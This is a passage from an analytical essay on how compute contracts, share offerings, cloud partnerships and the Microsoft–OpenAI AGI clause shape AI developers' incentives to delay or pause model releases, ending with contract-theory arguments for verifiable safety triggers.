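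The OpenAI figures are older and less complete. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) takes the revenue figure from the Financial Times, and the operating loss comes from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Reports of OpenAI's net loss for 2025 range from $38.5 billion to $60.4 billion, so the operating loss is a safer guide. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the $1.4 trillion total, but it is a year old. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported the IPO filing in June, when investors valued the company at $852 billion. Because the filing is confidential, outsiders lack the kind of breakdown that Anthropic has published.

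Anthropic's payments stretch over nearly two decades, but it expects to incur $451.6 billion of them by the end of 2030. After the first year, that averages about $117 billion a year through 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion at an annual rate, so it would have to grow by more than 70% to match these payments, before salaries and other costs.

But Anthropic held $131 billion in cash before the share offering and more than $200 billion after it, by Mowshowitz's account. If revenue stopped growing, it would fall about $163 billion short of these payments by the end of 2030. The cash would cover that shortfall, though other costs could use up the rest, and Mowshowitz expects the company to need still more computing power. Anthropic would be in much more trouble if customers left and revenue fell. A delay of a few weeks could threaten its ability to pay only if it caused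 such a fall.

### What a six-week delay costs

Suppose a company has annual revenue of $50 billion, and a new model would raise it by 10%, or $5 billion a year. If the company delays the model by six weeks, it forgoes 6/52 of that $5 billion, or about $580 million.

Suppose its computing contracts also require payments of $20 billion a year. About $2.3 billion will fall due during the six weeks, but the company would owe that even if it released the model on time, so it is not a cost of the delay. The contracts raise the cost of the delay only by removing a possible saving. A company that paid for computing as it used it would save the money it would have spent serving the extra demand. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on serving customers who brought in $16.28 billion, or about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, paying by use would save $0.09 billion,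 and the delay would cost $0.49 billion instead of $0.58 billion.

Growth can matter far more than the contracts. If revenue would double over the year with or without the new model, the delay would cost about $0.60 billion, because the 10% would apply to a slightly larger base. But if growth depends on new models, revenue may stay at its present level for six weeks and then follow the same path six weeks late. Revenue after *t* years is then $50 billion × 2^(*t* − 6/52) instead of $50 billion × 2^*t*, and the company loses about $5.3 billion in the first year.

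| What the delay does | Revenue lost in the first year |
|---|---|
| Postpones a 10% increase | $0.58 billion |
| Sets back growth of 20% a year by six weeks | $1.1 billion |
| Sets back growth of 100% a year by six weeks | $5.3 billion |
| Postpones a 10% increase and sends 2% of revenue to rivals for a year | $1.6 billion |
| Postpones a 10% increase and sends 5% of revenue to rivals for a year | $3.1 billion |

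Losing just over 1% of its revenue to rivals for a year costs a company as much as the postponed increase does. Losing revenue to rivals is a serious cost for Anthropic because customers on usage-based contracts can leave easily, but it would largely disappear if the rivals delayed too.

Anthropic's recent results help show which row is realistic. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, much faster than doubling in a year. Mowshowitz still considers this a weak quarter, and attributes the weakness partly to Anthropic models that people disliked and an impressive OpenAI model. Customers evidently respond to which company has the better model. But revenue kept growing even in that quarter, so six weeks without a new model would probably not stop growth completely, and $5.3 billion is likely too high.

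### A delay just before a share offering

A delay can cost a company more through a lower share offering price than through lost sales. Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 November that it would sell about 801 million shares itself, at $70 to $78 each, so each dollar on the share price was worth about $0.8 billion to the company. A delay that lowered the price by 72 cents would have cost it as much as the $0.58 billion in the example. The difference between the bottom and top of the range was worth $6.4 billion.

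Staff also have a personal interest in the share price. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Some of the people who judge whether a model is safe to release may therefore be richer if the market expects a release soon. They keep this interest after that day because most of their shares remain unsold.

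Outside shareholders have less power over Anthropic than they would over most listed companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. Outside shareholders therefore cannot simply vote out managers who delay a model. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of others it affects. Shareholders can still sell, and if sales lower the share price, it becomes more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in stock.

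A company does not always benefit from hiding bad news before a public offering. On the day it announced its price range, Anthropic also told investors that it had met its automated-research threshold. Its shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That implies an offer price of about $83, above the announced range, even though US share indexes were at seven-month lows. However, meeting the threshold no longer required a pause, so investors had little reason to expect lost sales. They might have reacted differently if Anthropic had also announced a six-month delay.

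A company can also postpone its public offering instead of rushing a model. OpenAI has postponed its own, probably until 2027. Barmann (2026) thinks the decision looks wise in a falling market (*Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*). Postponing removes a deadline for OpenAI's managers, but it also delays the money the offering would raise.

### Evidence that money changed a safety decision

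Anthropic's prospectus and the press coverage of it offer only circumstantial evidence that commercial pressure weakens the company's safety commitments. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) argues from this that pressure from public investors could increasingly set the company's commercial ambitions against its safety commitments. That may well happen, but companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and a warning that two aims could conflict does not identify a decision in which the company sacrificed one for the other.

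Mowshowitz draws a stronger conclusion from the same document. He thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. He also describes its core business plan as using AI to improve AI, which Anthropic says it must achieve or lose to its rivals. This is useful evidence about what the company intends, but it points to pressure from competition at least as much as from computing contracts or shareholders.

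Anthropic's marketing before the offering also fits the commercial explanation. On 2 September, when a public filing seemed days away, the company advertised that safeguards on its new models would interrupt users less often. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports reductions of 85% for medical and biology questions and roughly 60% per session for some cybersecurity users. OpenAI, at an earlier stage of its own offering, was then warning customers that safeguards on Astra might block legitimate work.

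The contrast is suggestive, but better safeguards would also interrupt legitimate users less. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing how many harmful requests got through before and after the change. If that number stayed the same or fell, Anthropic had improved its safeguards.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, identifies five places where the authority to hold a pause could lie, including management, customers and the partners who finance computing, and argues that none of them is now set up to do it. This structural argument could explain why a pause would not last, but it would take evidence from a particular case to show that a financing arrangement had ended or prevented one.

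Direct evidence would be a dated record showing that managers considered a payment or the share price when deciding on a test or release. *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's case over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins, put internal documents before a court. An exhibit that tied a release date to a computing contract would be stronger evidence than risk-factor disclosures.

### Why a large developer may be able to wait

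A pause in training can free computers for paying customers. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped new signups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of capacity. It had also paused some training runs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Siddiqui does not say that OpenAI used the freed computers to serve customers, but a company turning customers away has a good reason to do so.

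The amount of computing needed could be small. At Anthropic's first-half ratio of revenue to serving costs, a company would need about $85 million of computing to earn back the $0.58 billion in the example. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in those six months, so $85 million is less than 4% of its average six-week spending. The real amount would probably be higher, since the next customers may be less profitable than average and some research computers may be unsuitable for serving customers. But a company with a waiting list could plausibly recover the cost of a short delay this way.

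The computing freed by larger shifts would be harder to sell. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on computing for capabilities research. In its hypothetical example, that research falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%, and the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company would have to sell almost three times as much use of its existing models, and might have to cut prices to do it.

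This benefit also depends on what the company delays. Stopping training frees computers immediately, but withholding a finished model doesn't recover the computing power already spent on training it. Existing models also lose their appeal as rivals release better ones, so freed capacity offsets the cost of a short pause much more reliably than that of a long one.

Safety work also becomes more affordable as a company grows. A $500 million testing programme would take 10% of annual revenue at a company with revenue of $5 billion, but only 1% at one with $50 billion. The larger company may still decide not to pay for it. OpenAI, for example, was growing quickly when its Superalignment team reportedly failed to get the computing power it asked for.

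A valuable company also has more to lose from an accident. If the company in the example is worth $1 trillion and an accident could destroy it, a delay costing $0.58 billion makes sense for its owners as long as it lowers the chance of that accident by at least 0.06 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,700. Careful testing could easily reduce the risk by that much for a model that had a realistic chance of causing a catastrophe.

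The owners would still value the delay at less than it is worth to society, because they can lose no more than the company is worth. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would bear any losses that the insurers and the company could not pay.

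### Separating scale, debt and investor expectations

Scale, debt and investor expectations often arrive together, but they affect the cost of a delay differently. Scale alone matters less than it seems to. A company with revenue of $5 billion would lose $58 million from the six-week delay, the same 1.15% of annual revenue as the larger company. If it is also worth a tenth as much, it needs the same reduction in the chance of a ruinous accident to justify waiting. A larger company loses more from both a delay and an accident, and has an advantage only where the cost of safety work does not grow with revenue.

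Debt matters most when a company is close to being unable to repay it. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion if it delays releasing a model. If it releases the model early, it has a 40% chance of being worth $20 billion and a 60% chance of being worth nothing. Without debt, its owners should wait, because the gamble is worth only $8 billion on average. If the company owes $12 billion, waiting leaves the owners with nothing, while the gamble gives them a 40% chance of keeping $8 billion. The debt makes a bad risk attractive to the owners because the lenders bear most of the loss.

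Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was near this point on the figures available for 2026. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no debt in June and was spending only $46 million a quarter on its own buildings and equipment. Any financial pressure on OpenAI at that time therefore came mainly from other obligations and the need to raise more money. Anthropic has a large cash reserve, but it warned investors that missing some obligations could trigger defaults on others, bring forward debt repayments and endanger its access to computing power. Purchase commitments can therefore act like debt once a company has trouble paying them.

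Investor expectations can put pressure on a company even if it has no debt, because a disappointing forecast immediately lowers its share price. That pressure is strongest when the company needs to sell shares. High expectations also increase the value that an accident would destroy, so a smaller reduction in risk can justify a delay. If investors valued the $50 billion company at $250 billion, a six-week delay would have to lower the chance of a ruinous accident by 0.23 percentage points to be worthwhile, about four times the reduction needed at a $1 trillion valuation.

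The Future of Life Institute found that Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Competition could explain all four cases. A coming share offering cannot explain what Google and Meta did, because both went public many years ago and have large advertising businesses to pay for their AI work. An offering may still have mattered at Anthropic, which removed its general promise to pause almost nine months before its shares began trading.

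## What cloud partners can influence

A cloud partner may own shares in a developer and also supply its computers, resell its models and hold rights to the weights. These roles give it more ways to press for a release, or to carry on without the developer, than an ordinary shareholder, who can usually do little about a delay except complain or sell. Regulators found that Microsoft had considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial decisions. There is much less evidence that any partner has weakened a safety decision, and the clearest reported case is a single test of GPT-4 in India.

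### The channels of influence

Most of what outsiders know about these contracts comes from two regulators. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three in separate decisions, the most detailed of which is *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Both regulators read internal documents, but they were investigating competition, not safety. Both also redacted many passages, and the FTC report often doesn't identify which partnership a term comes from.

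Equity gives a partner a share of the profits and may give it votes, though it gave few in these partnerships. By early 2025, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI but had no right to appoint a director, according to the CMA. Its 2019 and 2021 contracts had included that right, but Microsoft never used it. Amazon and Google accepted non-voting stakes in Anthropic. A large investor can still have influence when a company needs its consent or its next investment, because the company has to offer something in return.

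Microsoft's strongest lever over OpenAI was probably its exclusive supply of computing power, which lasted until January 2025. The CMA concluded that this exclusivity gave Microsoft a means of putting significant pressure on OpenAI. During the investigation, OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft could not even materially influence it, but in September 2024 it described levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs. By then OpenAI had a reason to complain, because it was planning a restructuring in which Microsoft had a large interest. But the CMA also relied on Microsoft's internal documents, which supported OpenAI's later account.

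When a cloud partner withholds capacity, the developer decides what to give up. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decides how to divide its resources among research, safety work and products. If Microsoft delivered fewer computers than OpenAI wanted, OpenAI's managers would still choose whether safety research or a product launch got less capacity. Managers who gave a safety team the lowest priority are therefore responsible for that choice, even though a shortage can explain why the team had too little capacity.

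Resale rights can affect when a developer releases a model. FTC staff found that one partnership effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud. The developer also could not offer substantially better models through its own service. Under such a clause, a developer can still withhold a model, but if it wants to start with its own users, whom it can watch closely for misuse, it must also launch on the partner's cloud or wait.

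Rights to the weights matter most when the developer wants to stop and the partner does not. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that Microsoft kept its rights to model architecture, weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models. For a limited period, Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's confidential research, including models meant only for internal use. These rights may not have allowed Microsoft to release a model that OpenAI was holding back, but they make it harder for outsiders to be sure that OpenAI's decision to withhold a model keeps it out of use everywhere.

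Partners can also learn to build similar models themselves. According to the FTC's staff, at least one cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, and at least one partnership let the companies place engineers inside each other's teams. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2023 that Microsoft could continue the work if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". A developer's pause reduces risk much less if its partner can continue the work.

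A revenue share gives the partner a direct interest in early sales, but a cap on total payments can remove most of that interest. Suppose a developer owes its partner a share of revenue until 2030, capped at $30 billion in total, and would owe $40 billion without the cap. If a delay reduced the uncapped figure to $39 billion, the partner would still receive $30 billion, though some of it would arrive later. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft have been capped since April 2026, but the companies did not give the amount in their announcement.

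### How the partnerships differ

Anthropic has spread the same channels across several partners. The table gives the main terms as regulators and the companies described them, mostly in 2024 and 2025. An API is the interface that other companies' software uses to access a model.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported investment by January 2025 | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
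| Formal voice | Right to a board observer, December 2023 to July 2024 | Right to consult and advise management | Advisory input on key decisions |
| Computing | Exclusive supplier until January 2025 | Primary supplier, not exclusive | One of several suppliers |
| Resale | Exclusive for OpenAI's API until April 2026 | Not exclusive | Through Google's Vertex AI |
| CMA's finding | High level of material influence, but not control | No conclusion | No material influence |

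In UK merger law, a company has material influence over another if it can affect that company's behaviour in the marketplace, and control if it can determine that behaviour. In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence because the case met neither of its size tests. Anthropic's UK revenue did not exceed £70 million, and the CMA found no market in which the two companies together supplied at least a quarter. The decision is therefore not evidence that Amazon lacked influence. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* on Google is more informative because the CMA did consider the question there, and decided that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.

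The CMA's decision on Microsoft depended partly on its date, because the CMA judged the partnership as it stood in March 2025. Microsoft had loosened its exclusive supply of computing power to OpenAI weeks earlier, and the CMA gave weight to that change. Some critics suspected that government pressure for economic growth had shaped the outcome, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. Outsiders can't test this properly because so much of the evidence is blacked out. But the CMA had examples of OpenAI acting against Microsoft's interests, such as finding new investors and other suppliers.

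These findings are also old. Anthropic has since made far larger purchase commitments to Amazon and Google, and Microsoft has become both an investor and a third large supplier. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Microsoft has built Claude into its office software, which makes it a customer too. Having three suppliers makes it easier for Anthropic to resist pressure from any one of them, although it would struggle to replace a large one quickly.

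Cloud providers and AI developers depend on each other. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. A supplier with that much at stake cannot easily cut off its customer. The risk seemed lower when the deals were smaller, and one cloud company in the FTC study reasoned that it could resell the capacity or use it internally if its partner failed.

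Microsoft and Amazon now each have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A cloud company that sells both developers' models loses less when one of them delays a release, so it has less reason to press for one. The developer may lose more, however, because customers can switch to its rival without changing clouds. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, thinks OpenAI now "has to be the best of the best to attract cloud providers". Much of the pressure from partners may therefore be ordinary competition between developers whose models are sold on the same clouds, which can occur without any partner making demands.

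### The test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The board was supposed to evaluate models before deployment. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the incident in her testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent, because as OpenAI's models became more powerful, the company would need processes that it knew people were following reliably.

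Her account carries some weight because she gave it in court, where OpenAI's lawyers could question her. They got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. This helps OpenAI in a case Musk brought, but it does not contradict her account of the test.

Whether Microsoft broke an agreement depends on whose board it was. Some accounts describe it as a joint body of the two companies, while TechCrunch describes it as OpenAI's. If Microsoft helped run the board, it ignored a procedure it had accepted. If the board was OpenAI's alone, Microsoft may have been entitled to run the test, and OpenAI had shared its model without requiring Microsoft to follow its safety review. The contract and the board's records could settle this and show whether anyone at OpenAI had approved the test.

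A developer's promise not to deploy a model before testing it is incomplete if a partner can deploy the model first. Most commitments that developers have published concern their own conduct. Under a stronger commitment, the developer would withhold the model from partners until testing was finished, or make their right to use it depend on the results.

### Microsoft and the November 2023 board crisis

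In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its board could dismiss the chief executive. The CMA used public statements and the companies' internal documents to reconstruct how the board used this power and then lost the dispute that followed. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman and removed him as a director. It had not consulted Microsoft, which received less than an hour's notice of the announcement.

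On the evening of 19 November, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab. The next day a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft confirmed on the morning of 21 November that it would hire any of them who wanted to come. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that new directors would replace most of the board.

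The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events" when OpenAI's board removed and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives organized the petition for his return. Microsoft learned of the plans for the new board only indirectly, through Altman, and did not have the decisive say. It gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings that December and gave it up the following July.

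This dispute bears on safety because the board was the body that could overrule OpenAI's management, and it could do so well only if it could rely on what managers told it. No particular model was at issue, and the CMA found that the dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft. Altman's credibility was still in dispute in 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers attacked his credibility with testimony from former OpenAI figures, including Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, who had both sat on the 2023 board.

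Microsoft had influence even though it had no vote on that board. Hundreds of researchers can credibly threaten to leave together only if someone can employ them all and give them enough computing power to continue their work. Microsoft could do both, and it already had extensive rights to the technology they had been working on. Its offer to hire them probably made the staff's threat much more serious.

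### What the foundation and the Trust can do

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body meant to put the company's mission ahead of its investors' returns. The OpenAI Foundation, the original nonprofit renamed, appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can also halt a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts mainly through its power to elect most of the board.

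The foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, so a delay that lowers the company's value leaves the foundation less money for its charitable work. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, but the Trust could not veto the withdrawal of Anthropic's commitment to pause.

The foundation's and the Trust's powers are most useful against pressure from shareholder votes, but cloud partners mostly lack votes. Amazon cannot use non-voting shares to remove an Anthropic director who supports a delay. But neither the foundation nor the Trust can supply computing power if a partner withholds it, cancel rights that a partner already has, or make staff stay. OpenAI's nonprofit board had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but four days after it did so, most of its members were set to leave the board.

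These bodies could probably achieve more before a contract is signed than during a crisis. Directors chosen by the foundation or the Trust could insist that every new partnership let the developer suspend a partner's use of a model for safety reasons. They could also refuse any resale clause that rules out a gradual release, and require the company to have enough suppliers to survive losing one. A partner is much more likely to accept such terms while it is still competing for the developer's business.

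### Who can stop a model that several clouds sell

Before a release, the developer can decline to hand the model over to its cloud partners. After that, their influence depends on contracts that the public has not seen. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, and OpenAI (2026) announced in April that it could now offer all its products through any cloud company.

Each cloud company can remove a model from its own platform, but customers can then buy it elsewhere. A cloud company that held a model back for another month of testing would lose sales to its competitors without keeping the model off the market. Two developers that have each made a costly promise face the same problem one step up the supply chain.

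Among the companies involved, only the developer could make a decision that covers every platform, but it may not have kept the right to do so. Anthropic made a long-term commitment to give Amazon's cloud customers access to future generations of its models, according to the CMA. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032. The published terms do not show whether either developer can order a partner to withdraw a model that has proved dangerous. If the partner runs its own copy of the weights, the developer also needs the partner's cooperation to switch the model off.

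Selling through several clouds has mixed effects on safety. It gives each partner less leverage over the developer, which should make it easier for the developer to resist pressure for an early release. But it also means more companies have to act before a released model is fully withdrawn.

### The AGI clause from 2019 to 2026

For seven years, Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this condition through the companies' announcements. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so an investor could profit from the earlier systems without acquiring AGI, which OpenAI expected to matter most.

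| Period | What limited Microsoft's rights or payments | What someone had to establish |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Arrival of AGI | Whether a system met a broad definition |
| From 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | How much a system could earn |
| From October 2025 | AGI for some rights, fixed dates for others | Whether a declaration by OpenAI was correct |
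| From April 2026 | Fixed dates and a cap on payments | The date and the amount paid |

The $100 billion figure comes from documents that OpenAI gave to investors, which The Information described in December 2024. By that account, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to. An auditor can confirm what a company has earned but not what its systems are capable of earning, so the condition is less precise than the figure makes it look. Accounts of the clause also differ. Ticong describes the profit threshold as an alternative to a declaration by OpenAI's board, which had sole authority to make one.

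If OpenAI declared AGI, Microsoft could keep using existing models but might lose access to later ones. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. It had good reason to, since OpenAI would both make the decision and benefit from it.

The October 2025 agreement reduced that risk in two ways. An independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed it. OpenAI's revenue payments would still end when the panel confirmed a declaration, and Microsoft's rights to confidential research would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's technology for this before a declaration, it had to keep its models within limits on computing power.

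OpenAI's board thus gave up its sole authority to decide. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that the company needed Microsoft's approval to restructure at the time, and could have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not finished by the end of the year. Nobody has published the negotiating record, so the idea that OpenAI traded this authority for Microsoft's approval is an inference from the timing and the terms. The inference is plausible, and it shows how an investor without a board seat can still obtain a change in governance.

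When OpenAI announced its deal with Amazon in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that none of the October terms had changed. Two months later they replaced many of them. OpenAI now makes its revenue payments through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to the cap. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and Foley both conclude that the AGI clause is dead. The quoted phrase covers only the payments, but because the payments and the main licence have fixed end dates, a declaration of AGI would change little.

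### Amazon's undisclosed milestone

A similar condition may have reappeared in another contract. In February, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion immediately and another $35 billion if OpenAI went public or reached an AGI milestone. The companies were still negotiating then.

Amazon's later filing confirms part of this report. The events that can oblige Amazon to invest the rest include a public offering by OpenAI and a milestone. If the milestone is met, Amazon would have five business days to pay. GeekWire reports that Amazon redacted the milestone's definition, so the idea that it is AGI is speculation, and Altman has denied it. The milestone may also matter less now, because a confidential filing for a public offering can start the process, and OpenAI made one in June.

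The definition of the milestone matters for safety because $35 billion is a strong incentive to meet it. If the milestone is a level of capability, OpenAI has a reason to announce that it has reached that level, and if it is a sales target or a product launch, OpenAI has a reason to release models sooner. Amazon and OpenAI presumably agreed on something they could both check, but outsiders don't know what it is, so they can't tell whether OpenAI has met it.

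Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI, in return, added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion computing contract with Amazon. This brings its total commitment to Amazon's cloud business to $138 billion, almost three times the most that Amazon would invest.

### Why the companies moved to dates

Under the old clause, OpenAI gained from an early declaration of AGI, while Microsoft gained from a late one. Neither could safely leave the decision to the other, and a dispute would have been expensive for both. Suppose both companies expected OpenAI to pay another $12 billion under the clause, and a legal fight to cost each of them $1 billion. After legal costs, Microsoft would expect to receive $11 billion and OpenAI to spend $13 billion, so both would do better by settling on any fixed sum in between, such as $12 billion.

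Microsoft and OpenAI can settle on a fixed sum only if their expectations are close enough. If Microsoft thought AGI was distant and expected to receive $14 billion, it would want at least $13 billion. If OpenAI thought AGI was near and expected to pay $10 billion, it would offer at most $11 billion. No fixed sum would then satisfy both. Disagreement about how soon AGI would arrive may be one reason the vague clause lasted as long as it did.

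The change probably had other reasons besides a wish for clearer terms. OpenAI wanted to sell through other clouds, and had already made a deal with Amazon that Microsoft seemed inclined to dispute. Microsoft stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. Wes Miller, another analyst quoted by Foley, thought the new terms should also help distract regulators who were worried about Microsoft locking in customers. The companies emphasized predictability, which would also benefit OpenAI's future shareholders.

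The history of the clause is only indirect evidence about safety triggers. The companies could replace AGI with dates in this contract because they were dividing money, which they could do without knowing how capable the models were. A safety trigger has to follow capability, since a model may become dangerous well before or after any date chosen in advance. Microsoft also had a contract to enforce and billions of dollars at stake, whereas the people a safety promise protects usually have no contract with the developer.

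The expert panel of October 2025 is a closer parallel, but the companies dropped it after six months, apparently before OpenAI had declared AGI. The panel would have examined AGI only after OpenAI declared it, which protected Microsoft against a premature declaration. But a developer that must pause at a threshold is more likely to declare too late or not at all, so a safety panel would need the power to open an inquiry itself.

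The companies were also more specific about money than about safety, at least in public. Their October announcement gave end dates for Microsoft's licence and research rights, and a figure for OpenAI's cloud purchases. It made Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI subject to "appropriate safety guardrails", which it did not define.

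## When a verifiable trigger beats a developer's own judgement

A court can check a date or add up payments, but would struggle to decide whether the guardrails on Microsoft's use of a future OpenAI model were "appropriate". Economists have studied this difference since the 1980s, and the related question of when to fix a rule in advance since the 1970s. Their work helps explain why a promise tied to something outsiders can check may protect people better than the judgement of even a developer that understands the danger perfectly, and it also shows when such a promise does worse.

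### What a court or an inspector can establish

Two parties can both know something that neither can prove to anyone else. Rubinstein and Wolinsky credit *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) with first distinguishing verifiable information from information that the parties only observe.

In Grossman and Hart's model, the managers of two firms put effort into a joint project and later decide how to use their firms' assets. Each manager can see how hard the other worked, but a court cannot, so the contract cannot reward effort. The later decisions are too complicated to describe in advance. The contract can therefore settle only who owns each asset, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves out. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book and the contract does not mention a second printing. If the book sells well, the owner of the printing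 press decides whether to print more.

Like the printer, an AI developer decides whatever its promise leaves open, such as whether a test was fair or a safeguard good enough, because it owns the model. The public is in a weaker position than the publisher, which can offer to pay for another printing. Grossman and Hart's managers bargain to reach the decision that is best for the two of them, with no one representing people outside the deal.

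Giving an outside body control over everything the promise leaves open would have its own drawback. Grossman and Hart show that a manager who loses control of an asset may invest too little in the project. By the same reasoning, a developer might spend less on looking for dangers if a regulator could stop any model for any reason. A power to stop a model only under stated conditions would do less to discourage that spending.

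A pause is easy to describe in advance, but it is hard to prove that a model is dangerous enough to require one. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, associate a similar problem with a 1988 paper by Oliver Hart and John Moore. In that problem, the parties know which actions will be possible but cannot prove to a court what each action is worth to them.

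Maskin and Tirole argue that gaps in a contract often matter less than economists assume. Parties who cannot describe the future may still be able to forecast how well each could do in it. They can agree on those results now and fill in the details later, using a procedure that gives them reason to be honest. A developer could similarly commit to an acceptable level of risk and choose the tests after it has built the model.

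But Maskin and Tirole assume that both parties eventually learn the true situation. Their main result also requires that the parties cannot renegotiate, although another version allows renegotiation if the parties are risk-averse. Outsiders usually do not learn what a developer knows, and the developer can amend its promise without their consent. Leaving the tests open is therefore much safer if someone other than the developer will choose them.

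### Why a sincere plan may not last

Even if outsiders could verify everything, a developer might sincerely promise to pause and later have good reasons not to. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a fixed rule, even if everyone agrees on the goal and the government knows exactly what its actions will do. This can happen because people act before the government decides, based on what they expect it to do.

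One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. If people knew that the government would never pay for flood defences there, they would build elsewhere. But they expect the government to protect any houses that are built. So they build there, and the government then builds dams and levees, which by that point is the sensible thing to do.

A developer's customers, investors and suppliers can put it in the same position. Suppose the developer would lose 5 by pausing if these groups had prepared for a pause, 12 by pausing if they had not, and 10 by releasing a dangerous model. If the groups expect the developer to release on schedule, they do not prepare, and the developer does better to release, even though pausing would have been the better choice if they had expected a pause and prepared for it. The long computing contracts that developers sign are like the houses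 built on the flood plain. A trigger that everyone expected to bind would give a developer reason to sign more flexible contracts.

Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it does not depend on a conflict between greedy rulers and everyone else. Hiring more conscientious managers would therefore not remove it. The trigger also has to be hard to change, for example because amendments take effect only after a year. With such a delay, Anthropic's general commitment to pause, which it removed in February 2026, would still have been in force that November, when the company declared its automated-research threshold met.

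### Deciding before or after the event

Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit, from a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write than standards but less to apply.

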